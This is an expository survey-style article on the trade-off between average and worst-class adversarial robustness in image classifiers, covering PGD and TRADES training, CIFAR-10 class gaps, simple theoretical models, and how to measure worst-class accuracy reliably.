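# The trade-off between average and worst-class adversarial robustness, and whether it can be avoided

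## Adversarial training, average robustness and the weakest class

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to keep its answer when an attacker slightly alters the input. Researchers have studied it mostly on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. It works within limits, but it protects some classes better than others. On the most common test set, an attacker can fool a typical adversarially trained model on four in five cat pictures but only one in three car pictures. Since 2020, researchers have studied in a small number of papers whether a developer can strengthen the weak classes without lowering average robustness.

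### Adversarial examples and the PGD attack

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed so little that a person would hardly notice, but that the model gets wrong. For images, researchers usually limit the attacker by capping the change to any single pixel value. On a scale from 0 to 255, the attacker may move each value up or down by at most 8. This cap is called the perturbation radius, written ε, and is given in papers as 8/255 because software usually rescales pixel values to lie between 0 and 1. It is a bound in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures only the largest single change. Some work instead uses a bound in the ℓ2 norm, which measures the Euclidean length of the whole change.

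Within the cap, the attacker has a search problem: find the allowed change that makes the model's loss as large as possible. The loss is the number that training pushes down, and it grows as the model puts less probability on the correct class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard way of searching. The attacker starts at a random point inside the cap, works out for each pixel value which direction raises the loss, moves every value one small step α in that direction, and pulls back any value that has gone past the limit. Then the attacker repeats the step:

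$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

x is the original image, y its correct class, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each slope, and Π pulls the result back within the allowed distance of x. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 during training and twenty for their hardest test. For a handful of images, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points and reached nearly the same loss every time, so they treated PGD as a fair stand-in for any attack that relies on gradients. Stronger attacks developed since then have lowered the measured robustness.

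### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

For each training image, PGD first looks for the most damaging allowed change δ. The training step then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the changed image. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly (its clean accuracy) and 45.8% under the twenty-step attack. The same design reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. More recent robust models still lose clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found a loss of between 4.8 and 7.8 percentage points on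 CIFAR-10.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed a loss that lets the developer choose how much of that price to pay. They split a model's errors under attack into two parts. Some images it gets wrong even without an attack. Others it gets right, but they sit so close to a boundary between classes that an allowed change carries them across. Their loss, TRADES, has one term for each part:

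$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\left(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')\right)\right]$$

In this formula, fθ(x) is the model's list of class probabilities for x, and D measures how much two such lists differ, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second term does not use the correct label. It penalises any prediction, right or wrong, that shifts under attack. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues wrote as 1/λ, sets the strength of this penalty. When they raised β from 1 to 5 on a ResNet-18, a small standard network, accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.7% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.0% to 81.7%. Their main experiments used β = 1 and β = 6.

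That is a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, and it is easy to confuse with the trade-off between the average class and the weakest one. The two can change separately, but both involve a loss that doesn't distinguish between classes, since both formulas above simply average over training images. A training run can therefore reach a low loss by doing very well on easy classes and badly on a hard one.

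### Average, worst class and the frontier

Suppose there are K classes with equally many test images. The robust accuracy of class c is the share of its images that the model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the radius:

$$R_c = \Pr\left[\,f_\theta \text{ predicts } y \text{ on } x+\delta \text{ for every } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\middle|\; y = c\,\right]$$

Average robust accuracy and worst-class robust accuracy are then

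$$R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} R_c, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_{c} R_c$$

Nobody can test every perturbation δ, so in practice papers report accuracy against one particular attack. Worst-class accuracy can never exceed the average, so any accuracy guaranteed for the weakest class is also guaranteed for the average. The reverse does not hold, since with ten classes the average can be 50% while the weakest class is at zero.

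*Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher, 2023) reports a small set of results that illustrates the trade-off between average and worst-class robust accuracy. Its method, class focused online learning (CFOL), draws training images more often from classes that currently have a high loss, and a parameter γ sets how much of the sampling stays uniform. All the models below are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with twenty-step PGD.

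| Training | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 51.6 | 20.7 |
| CFOL, γ = 0.9 | 51.1 | 27.2 |
| CFOL, γ = 0.7 | 50.9 | 29.7 |
| CFOL, γ = 0.5 | 50.1 | 30.8 |
| Training twice, the second time with fixed extra sampling of weak classes | 50.7 | 21.8 |

Take any two of the first four rows: one has the better average and the other the better weakest class. Together they form the frontier of this little collection. The last row lies behind it, since CFOL at γ = 0.7 beats it on both counts. (The first four rows are means of three runs, and the worst-class figures vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.4 to 5.2 points, so the exact shape is uncertain.)

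Changing γ moves the model along the frontier, trading some average robustness for worst-class robustness or the reverse. A better training method may move the whole frontier outwards, so that both can rise. A frontier drawn from experiments describes only the models trained so far, so it cannot by itself show that the trade-off is unavoidable.

### The image sets

Nearly all the evidence comes from a few collections of small photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, made up of four vehicles (airplane, automobile, ship and truck) and six animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse), with 1,000 test images per class. CIFAR-100 has similar images but a hundred classes, which its makers grouped into twenty "superclasses" of five related classes, and only 100 test images per class. STL-10 resembles CIFAR-10, with a monkey in place of the frog, but has larger images and far fewer labelled ones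 to train on. In all three, every class has the same number of training images, so a classifier's poor performance on one class can't be explained by the usual reason, that the class has too few training examples.

### The discovery of the gap

Three groups reported the problem at about the same time. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) wrote down their experimental protocol before running it, then compared accuracy class by class on datasets ranging from handwritten digits (MNIST) to ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. "Cat" was much more vulnerable than the other CIFAR-10 classes. Under ordinary training, the pattern of strong and weak classes hardly changed when they switched the network architecture, optimiser or learning-rate schedule, so they concluded that the data caused it.

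Later papers tend to start from the figures that Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) reported in *To be Robust or to be Fair*. They trained a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 with PGD at radius 8/255 and measured robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. The average was 56.4%, but the error was 82.4% for "cat" and 34.3% for "car" (the automobile class). An ordinarily trained network had a robust error of 100% in every class, so adversarial training helped all of them, but it reduced the error by about 66 points for cars and only about 18 for cats. Error on clean images also rose more for cats, by 23.5 points compared with 4.3 for cars.

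Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, found a gap between the most and least robust classes on all six datasets they tested. The gap was about 6 points on MNIST, 40 to 50 points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and the street-number dataset SVHN, and up to 80 points on ImageNet, where they plotted twelve randomly chosen classes. On CIFAR-10 they tested each of four training methods against five attacks, and automobile was the most robust class and cat the least in all twenty combinations.

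One result in that grid shows that the gap between the best and worst class can be a misleading way to compare models. Under PGD, the model with plain adversarial training had 52.1% average robust accuracy and 25.3% on cats, while the TRADES model had 56.3% and 29.4%. The TRADES model was better on both measures, but its gap was also larger, 51.1 points against 46.3, because accuracy rose more on automobiles than on cats. Ranking the two models by the gap would therefore favor the one that is less robust on cats, while ranking them by worst-class robust accuracy would not.

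Adversarial training seems to enlarge an existing gap between classes rather than create one, though the early papers disagree about this, at least in wording. Xu and colleagues wrote that ordinary training does not show the problem, while Benz and colleagues found a milder version of it there. But Xu and colleagues' own ordinary model had a modest gap, with a clean error of 11.3% for cats and 1.8% for cars. Tian and colleagues found that the difference between the best and worst classes on CIFAR-10 was five times as large after adversarial training. The gap under ordinary training also depends on how good the classifier is. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) includes an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model with a mean accuracy of only 78%, whose accuracy without any attack is 91.4% for automobiles and 62.5% for cats.

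With more classes or less data, the weakest class can lose all protection. On CIFAR-100, Pethick and colleagues measured an average robust accuracy of 28.2% for plain adversarial training and 0% for the worst class, meaning the attack succeeded on every test image in that class. On STL-10, the figures were 36.9% and 5.9%. TRADES does not solve this problem either. *DAFA* (2024), a paper on a class-weighting method, reports that TRADES reached 25.6% on average and 1.33% for the worst class on CIFAR-100.

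The pattern has persisted through several years of progress on average robustness. Ten CIFAR-10 models that *Auto-ART* (2026) took from RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust classifiers, had average robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69% at radius 8/255. The best of the ten ranked only fifth on the leaderboard, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) examined 17 other CIFAR-10 entries, trained for the ℓ2 norm, and found that cat was the weakest class in 76% of them. They also found that the more robust models tended to have larger differences between classes. Their score is an average safety margin computed from the model's confidence, not an accuracy under attack, so it cannot be converted into the percentages above. A larger difference between classes also does not mean that the model is less robust on cats,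 as the TRADES example shows.

### Why the weakest class matters

Developers have reason to look beyond average robustness when attackers may target particular classes or when some mistakes are more serious than others. Benz and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can concentrate on the vulnerable class. Against Xu and colleagues' model, an attacker who can choose the class succeeds 82.4% of the time, compared with 56.4% when attacks are spread evenly across classes. The weak class may also be one that matters a great deal. Pethick and colleagues give the example of a street-sign reader with 99% average accuracy that never recognises a stop sign.

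The most important class may not be the weakest. If a developer knows in advance that "pedestrian" is critical, the sensible goal is to improve that class's robust accuracy, which Benz and colleagues treat as a separate problem. Worst-class robust accuracy is the natural measure when nobody knows beforehand which class an attacker will pick, or when every class must meet some minimum.

Much of this literature uses the term "fairness", which can mislead because the groups are image classes, such as cats and trucks, rather than groups of people. Xu and colleagues called the problem "robust fairness" and defined the goal as equal accuracy and equal robustness for every output class. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, distinguish image-based work of this kind, which equalises performance across labels, from their own experiments on census income records, which compare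 decisions for men and women. Results about one kind of fairness do not carry over to the other. Equality between classes is also a different aim from helping the weakest class, since a developer could achieve equality by making the model worse on stronger classes such as cars.

The first experiments do not make clear whether helping the weakest class has to lower the average, or what determines the size of any drop. On CIFAR-100, CFOL with γ = 0.5 raised the worst class from zero to 4% and lowered the average by 3 points. When Pethick and colleagues used the same method on STL-10, the worst class rose from 5.9% to 12.3% and the average rose from 36.9% to 37.6%.

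## When a gain for the weakest class must cost the average

If a model's average robust accuracy is already as high as its architecture allows, any gain for the weakest class must be offset by losses in other classes. Most trained models are probably below that maximum, so their average and worst-class robust accuracy can rise together, as they did when Pethick and colleagues used CFOL on STL-10.

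### What the other classes pay

With K classes of equal size, the class accuracies add up to K times the average. Suppose a new training method raises the weakest class, w, by g percentage points and changes the average by d. The remaining classes must then change, in total, by

$$\sum_{c \neq w} \Delta R_c = Kd - g$$

In their main CIFAR-10 comparison, Pethick and colleagues used CFOL to raise worst-class robust accuracy from 23.5% to 32.0%, while the average fell from 51.38% to 50.14%. These figures differ slightly from the three-run means given earlier. With g = 8.5, d = −1.24 and K = 10, the other nine classes lost a total of 20.9 points, or about 2.3 each on average. If a different class became the weakest, the original one gained more than 8.5 points and the rest lost more than 20.9 in total. The mean of the two weakest classes rose from 24.0% to 33.0%. If these were the same two classes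 before and after, the other eight lost a total of 30.4 points, or 3.8 each on average.

By the same formula, the average would not fall as long as the other nine classes lost at most 8.5 points in total, just under one point each. Even if none of them lost anything, the average would rise by only 0.85 points, so even a large gain for the weakest class barely changes the average.

This is bookkeeping, though. It gives the total loss but doesn't settle whether the other classes had to lose anything.

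### Why a free gain needs an imperfect model

If a model has the highest average robust accuracy of any that its architecture can represent, switching to another one with a stronger weakest class lowers the average, unless the two tie. This is true for any images and any attack. So if someone raises both the average and the weakest class's accuracy without changing the architecture or the attack, the original model did not have the highest possible average.

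Several classifiers can tie for the lowest possible average error under attack. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) studies when the classifier with the lowest such error is essentially unique in two-class problems. For two normal distributions with the same spread, it is unique as long as the perturbation radius is less than half the distance between their centres. At exactly half the distance, the attacker can bring the two centres together, so every threshold has an average robust accuracy of 50%. A developer could then raise the weaker class from 0% to 50% without lowering the average, but all of these classifiers are useless. Frank also cites a distribution with ties at every radius above zero, and nobody has found general conditions that rule ties out.

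In practice, shortfalls in training probably matter more than ties. One possible source is the loss, because training cannot minimise the number of errors directly and instead minimises a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. Frank proved that, for data with a continuous distribution, minimising a convex surrogate also minimises error under attack exactly when the best robust classifier is essentially unique. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) describes experiments with restricted families of models in which every model made some errors, and several surrogate losses failed to lead to the best classifier in the family. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 likewise all make many errors under attack.

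Overfitting can also leave a network less robust than its architecture allows. Robust accuracy on test images often peaks partway through training, then declines as the network fits its training images too closely. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) compares the best and final checkpoints of a ResNet-18 on three datasets. Its training method left only a small gap between the two checkpoints and produced a more robust network at both than four standard methods did, so those methods had not reached the limit of the architecture.

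Randomness and badly chosen settings also leave room for improvement. Two runs that differ only in their random seed reach different robust accuracies, so at least one of them is below the best. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, raising the TRADES weight β from 1 to 6 increased average robust accuracy from 42.3% to 50.7% and worst-class robust accuracy from 15.3% to 22.4%. Clean accuracy fell by 5 points.

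*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) offers more direct evidence that hard classes can gain robustness without lowering the average. It splits the CIFAR-10 classes into an easy half (airplane, automobile, horse, ship and truck) and a hard half (bird, cat, deer, dog and frog). A method that treats hard training examples differently raised average robust accuracy in each half, although a single class in the easy half could still have lost accuracy.

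Nobody knows how far today's networks are from the best average they could reach.

### A worked example with one threshold

A small example shows how the cost grows. Suppose the model reduces each image to a single number, and the attack has already shifted that number as far as the radius allows. After the attack, the hard class follows a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 2, and the easy class one with mean −1.5 and standard deviation 1. The model predicts "hard" above a threshold b and "easy" below it. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the robust accuracies are

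$$R_{\text{hard}}(b) = \Phi\left(\frac{1.5 - b}{2}\right), \qquad R_{\text{easy}}(b) = \Phi(b + 1.5)$$

| Threshold b | Hard class (%) | Easy class (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 72.6 | 96.4 | 84.5 |
| −0.08 | 78.5 | 92.2 | 85.4 |
| −0.20 | 80.2 | 90.3 | 85.3 |
| −0.35 | 82.3 | 87.5 | 84.9 |
| −0.50 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| −0.80 | 87.5 | 75.8 | 81.6 |

The average is highest at b ≈ −0.08. Moving the threshold from there to −0.2 raises the hard class by 1.7 points and lowers the average by only 0.1. Moving it to −0.5 instead raises the hard class by 5.6 points and lowers the average by 1.2, which is a little over three times the gain for about thirteen times the reduction in the average. Beyond −0.5, the easy class becomes the weakest, and any further shift lowers both the average and the worst class.

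To see why, consider the images close to the threshold. A small shift to the left rescues the hard images there and gives up the easy ones. At the best average, the two groups are equally dense at the threshold, because otherwise a small shift one way or the other would improve the average. The first exchanges are therefore almost one for one. At b = −0.2 the model gives up about 1.2 easy images for every hard image it rescues, and at −0.5 it gives up two. The slope of the average is

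$$\frac{dR_{\text{avg}}}{db} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\varphi(b+1.5) - \frac{1}{2}\,\varphi\left(\frac{1.5-b}{2}\right)\right]$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The slope is zero at the best average. Close to that point, the hard class's gain grows in proportion to the shift, while the cost to the average grows with its square.

The first row of the table represents a badly trained model. Moving its threshold from 0.30 to −0.08 raises accuracy on the hard class by 6.0 points and average accuracy by 0.9. The easy class still loses 4.2 points, so "free" here means only that the average does not fall.

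Real networks have more than one threshold to adjust, but *DAFA* reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. A setting λ controls how strongly its method shifts training effort towards harder classes, and λ = 0 is plain TRADES. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 increased worst-class robust accuracy from 21.3% to 26.1% and lowered the average by 0.3 points. Raising it to 1.0 added another 4.5 points to the worst class and lowered the average by a further 0.5. Raising it to 1.5 added only 1.5 points to the worst class and lowered the average by another 0.7. At λ = 2.0, both worst-class and average accuracy fell. The worst-class figures have standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.6 points, so the worst-class gain from λ = 1.0 to 1.5 could be partly noise.

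### Classes that vary more

The threshold example assumes that one class is harder. Xu and colleagues tried to explain why with a similar model in d dimensions. The two classes are equally common, and each follows a normal distribution. Each coordinate has mean η and standard deviation rσ in the hard class, with r > 1, and mean −η and standard deviation σ in the easy class. The classifier is linear, so it compares a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold. By symmetry, the best weights are all equal, which leaves only the threshold to choose.

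An attack of radius ε (smaller than η) moves each class's coordinates towards the other class by ε. Write m for half the distance between the two means, per coordinate, after the attack. In this model m = η − ε, and the classifier with the best average robust accuracy has these robust errors:

$$\text{hard: } \Phi\left(-rA + \sqrt{A^2 + q}\right), \qquad \text{easy: } \Phi\left(A - r\sqrt{A^2 + q}\right)$$

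$$A = \frac{2\sqrt{d}\,m}{(r^2-1)\,\sigma}, \qquad q = \frac{2\ln r}{r^2-1}$$

The class with the larger spread always has the larger error, and the gap vanishes if the spreads are equal. With d = 1, σ = 1, r = 2 and m = 1.5, the formulas give the second row of the table above.

In their main result, Xu and colleagues proved that the best robust classifier has a higher clean error on the hard class than the best ordinary classifier, and a lower one on the easy class. In the threshold example, suppose the means were ±2 before an attack of radius 0.5. The best threshold is then −0.34 for clean accuracy and −0.08 for average robust accuracy. Switching from the first to the second raises the hard class's clean error from 12.1% to 14.9% and lowers the easy class's from 4.8% to 2.8%.

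Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, let the two classes differ in mean, spread and size. They measured inequality by the variance of the class robust accuracies, so their theorems are about differences between classes, not about the weakest class itself. They proved that this variance grows with the training radius when class −1 varies at least as much as class +1. The variance also grew with the training radius in their CIFAR-10 experiments. In the threshold example, the gap between the classes also widens, from robust accuracies of 82.1% and 87.7% at the ordinary threshold of −0.34 to 78.5% and 92.2% at the robust threshold of −0.08.

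Ma and colleagues also derived a gap between classes with equal spread, where Xu and colleagues found none. Their gap depends on a positive constant that they don't explain in the main text. Matching their formula to the standard solution for two normal distributions implies that the constant is d times the logarithm of the ratio between the class sizes. For classes of equal size, as in CIFAR-10, the constant is zero and the gap disappears. Ma and colleagues then argued that, with equal spreads, adversarial training makes robust accuracy more unequal than ordinary training does. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, found a missing step and a false inequality in their proof, so the claim remains unproved.

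If spread is the cause, narrowing the classes during training should help. *Learning Fair Robustness via Domain Mixup* (Zhong and Tandon, 2024) proves for linear classifiers that blending training inputs from the same class can reduce the gap in robustness between classes, and it also reports smaller gaps on CIFAR-10. In the threshold example, blending pairs in equal parts halves both variances and moves the best training threshold from −0.08 to −0.28. On unblended data, this move raises the hard class's robust accuracy by 2.8 points and lowers the average by 0.3 points.

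### Classes that lie close together

*DAFA* puts more weight on the distance between classes. Its model keeps the unequal spreads but places the easy class's mean at −aη, with a ≥ 1, so that

$$m = \frac{(1+a)\,\eta}{2} - \varepsilon$$

Two theorems follow from the formula, and both hold with or without an attack. As a grows and the classes move apart, the hard class's error falls, and so does the gap between the classes. Attacks widen the gap because the radius enters the formula only as a reduction in distance, so an attack affects the best achievable errors just as moving the classes closer together would. With means at ±2 and spreads as in the threshold example, the gap is about 7 points without an attack and about 14 points at radius 0.5. At that radius, moving the means one unit further apart would bring the gap back to 7 points.

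In a two-class model, however, distance alone cannot create the gap. The distance between the cat and dog classes is the same for both, so with equal spreads both are equally hard to classify. Distance can create a gap when there is a third class, which *DAFA* shows with three normal distributions of equal spread in a row, where the middle one is the hardest.

Suppose the three class means are −3, 0 and 2, every standard deviation is 1, and the thresholds are midway between neighbouring means. Without an attack, the accuracies are 93.3%, 77.5% and 84.1%. An attack of radius 0.5 reduces them to 84.1%, 53.3% and 69.1%. The middle class loses 24 points and the others 9 and 15, because the attacker can push its images out on either side. Helping the middle class takes less accuracy from its nearer neighbour than from the farther one. Without an attack, raising its accuracy by 2 points lowers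 that of the class at 2 by about 2.2 points, or that of the class at −3 by about 2.6.

*DAFA* tests the idea on CIFAR-10 in three ways, all with TRADES models:

- **Changing the company of the cat class.** One model learned to separate cats from birds, deer, dogs and horses. Another learned to separate cats from airplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks. Cat had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes among the animals and the highest among the vehicles.
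- **Pairing birds with one other class.** The partners were deer, horse and truck, in order of increasing distance from birds. With each step, accuracy on birds rose and the gap between the two classes shrank. The three partners were about equally easy to tell from one another, which makes it less likely that their own difficulty explains the result.
- **Comparing all ten classes.** Robust accuracy correlated with a class's average distance from the others, but not with the variance within the class.

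The cat experiment is the strongest evidence because the cat images stayed the same and only the other classes changed. The spread of the cat class therefore cannot by itself explain why cats are the weakest class in one task and the strongest in the other. The comparison across ten classes is weaker evidence because it has only ten data points and measures both distance and variance in the trained network's internal features. A network that confuses cats with dogs will tend to place them close together, so a short distance may partly result from low accuracy. Another limitation is that the theorem by Xu and colleagues uses the variance of the inputs, not of these features.

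*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that cat is closer in meaning to dog, bird and deer than to automobile and truck, and that models confuse similar classes more often. Xu and colleagues' class-by-class errors are also evidence against each class having a single fixed level of difficulty. Their ordinary network had similar error rates on clean deer and horse images, at 6.1% and 5.2%, but after adversarial training the robust errors were 74.7% for deer and 47.0% for horses.

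### What two-class linear models cannot show

The simple models are inconsistent with some basic facts about real networks. In the threshold example, the ordinary classifier has 82.1% robust accuracy on the hard class, which is higher than the robust classifier's, whereas a real ordinary network has zero robust accuracy on every class. The theorem by Xu and colleagues predicts that adversarial training lowers clean error on the easy class, but in their CIFAR-10 results clean error rose in all ten classes, by 2.9 to 23.5 points.

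Hu and colleagues offer a possible reason for that rise. In their theory, which covers only clean accuracy, coordinates differ in how useful and how easily attacked they are, but both classes have the same spread. A robust classifier then relies less on coordinates that an attacker can easily flip, even though these help on clean images. If the classes are the same size, clean accuracy falls equally in both. The gap between them becomes wider than under ordinary training only when one class is more common, and CIFAR-10's classes are all the same size.

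The shape of the distributions also matters. When Hu and colleagues replaced the normal distribution with one that produces extreme values far more often, adversarial training could narrow the gap in clean accuracy instead of widening it. In experiments on CIFAR-10 cats and dogs, the extra gap from adversarial training shrank to almost nothing when one class was made five or ten times as common as the other, whereas the theory for normal distributions predicts that it would grow. Hu and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 images are more scattered than normal distributions allow.

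The linear models also don't show whether the hard class can gain without lowering the average. Each theorem describes a linear classifier with fixed inputs whose weights already give the best possible average, with unlimited data and no overfitting, so any change that helps the hard class must lower the average. A real network, however, can learn new features that separate cats from dogs more reliably, and so improve on both classes at once.

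## Measuring both numbers well enough to see a trade-off

Helping a weak class can reduce average accuracy by as little as the first 0.1-point drop in the threshold example, which would be ten of the 10,000 images in CIFAR-10's test set. The noise in worst-class accuracy is much larger than that, and a careless test can show a gain of several points when there is none. It helps to settle on the attack first, then work out the sampling error, and then compare methods.

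### Choosing the attack

An attack can miss harmful changes to an input, so accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Many papers use twenty-step PGD (PGD-20) with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two reasons PGD can fail. Its step size is fixed, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanishes when the model is very confident. They demonstrated the second problem on a CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were almost all zero. Dividing the model's output scores by a constant made PGD far more effective, even though this changes none of the model's predictions.

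The CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, uses a different loss:

$$L_{\text{CW}} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

Here z_i is the model's score for class i before it converts scores into probabilities. The loss is positive when a wrong class has the highest score, so the attacker directly targets the wrong class that scores highest.

Croce and Hein's own test, AutoAttack, needs no tuning by the user. It combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other targeting nine wrong classes in turn with a rescaled loss similar to the CW loss. The others are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times. The nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of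 99 on CIFAR-100.

AutoAttack is slow, so *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) introduced a faster replacement, Adaptive Auto Attack (A³). A³ uses its early successes to choose good starting points and gradually stops attacking the hardest images. On 47 models, it found robust accuracies about 0.1 percentage points below AutoAttack's on average, with roughly a tenth of the forward passes. The same experiments show that PGD can badly overestimate robustness. One defence had 52.8% robust accuracy under PGD but 1.35% under AutoAttack.

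Adversarially trained models rarely collapse like that, but a weak attack can still change which method looks best. In *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the models below on CIFAR-10, all with the same large network (WideResNet-34-10). FRL is Xu and colleagues' method for giving weak classes more weight and larger radii, FAAL is a later reweighting method, and the last row shows results for Jin and colleagues' penalty on confusions between classes. Each cell gives average and worst-class robust accuracy in percent.

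| Model | PGD-20 | CW, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.32 / 27.1 | 53.92 / 24.8 | 52.51 / 23.2 |
| TRADES, then FRL | 53.16 / 40.6 | 51.39 / 36.3 | 49.97 / 35.4 |
| TRADES, then FAAL | 56.07 / 43.3 | 54.16 / 38.6 | 52.45 / 35.4 |
| TRADES, then confusion penalty | 57.83 / 44.6 | 56.09 / 39.7 | 53.46 / 36.3 |

Under PGD-20, FAAL's worst-class robustness is 2.7 points higher than FRL's, but under AutoAttack the two are level. FAAL also seems to raise the average by 0.75 points under PGD-20, but this gain disappears under AutoAttack. Subtracting a fixed amount from PGD results would not correct this, because PGD-20 overstates worst-class robustness by 3.9 points for TRADES and 7.9 for FAAL.

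AutoAttack or A³ is therefore the sensible choice for a final comparison, with the same attack used on every model. Croce and Hein called AutoAttack a minimal test, and their caution is justified. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences with attacks tailored to each, and concluded that this tailoring cannot be automated. A surprisingly large gain for one class is also worth checking with a tailored attack, for example one with extra restarts aimed at the classes the model most often confuses with it.

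### Counting the test images

If a class has n test images and a robust accuracy of R, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}$$

CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a class accuracy of 30% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The standard error of the average, which uses all 10,000 images, is about 0.5 points. To save time, some researchers run AutoAttack on a sample of images; *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, used 1,024 per model. That is reasonable for an average, but a CIFAR-10 sample of that size would contain only about 100 cats, so an accuracy of 30% on that class would have a standard error of about 4.5 points.

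CIFAR-100 has this problem even when researchers use the full test set, which has only 100 images per class. A rise in worst-class accuracy from 1% to 2% can come from a single image, and the standard error at 2% is 1.4 points, so such a rise alone can't be distinguished from noise.

Two models tested on the same images can be compared more precisely than these figures suggest, because the images that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose a new model resists the attack on 80 cat images where the old one fails, and fails on 50 where the old one succeeds. The gain is 3.0 points with a standard error of 1.1, compared with about 2 if the two test results were treated as independent. Researchers need to save the result for every image to calculate this, but doing so takes almost no extra effort.

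### Taking the minimum over classes

The lowest of several noisy measurements tends to be too low. If two CIFAR-10 classes both have a true robust accuracy of 30%, the lower measured value will be about 29.2% on average. The bias grows with more classes and fewer images per class. If ten CIFAR-100 classes each have a true robust accuracy of 5% and the rest are much higher, the measured worst-class accuracy will be about 2% on average.

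This bias doesn't cancel when researchers compare methods. Plain adversarial training often leaves one class clearly behind the others, so that class is nearly always the measured minimum and the bias is small. When a method brings several weak classes to a similar level, its measured minimum has a larger downward bias, so the comparison slightly understates its gain.

The weakest class can also change. If it changes from cats to deer, for example, worst-class accuracy rises by less than accuracy on cats. Jin and colleagues found that the class with the lowest robust accuracy on the training images may not be the lowest on the test images, and that FRL and FAAL made the training and test rankings of the classes agree less. A table of every class's accuracy on images outside the training set shows these changes.

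Researchers can calculate worst-class robust accuracy over several training runs in two ways. They can find the lowest class accuracy in each run and average those minimums, which estimates how the weakest class of a typical model will perform. Or they can average each class's accuracy over the runs and then take the minimum, which shows the class on which the method performs worst and has less downward bias. The two results can differ by a percentage point or more, so a paper should state which one it reports.

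### Seeds, epochs and checkpoint selection

Training also adds noise. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CFA*, followed one CIFAR-10 model through 200 epochs (passes over the training set) of plain adversarial training. Between epochs 101 and 120, worst-class robust accuracy often changed by nearly 10 points from one epoch to the next, while the average changed by less than 1. The average peaked at 53.2% at epoch 108, when accuracy on the weakest class was 23.5%. Two epochs later, the average was 52.6% and the weakest class was at 28.1%. Choosing a different epoch therefore raised worst-class accuracy by 4.6 points, as much as some methods in this field do.

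A developer may well prefer epoch 110, but has to choose it using a validation set, images kept out of both training and the final test. Choosing on the test images inflates the score. Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints whose worst-class scores scatter independently around the same level, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be 3.7 points above that level on average. This inflation would also be larger for methods with erratic training than for stable ones.

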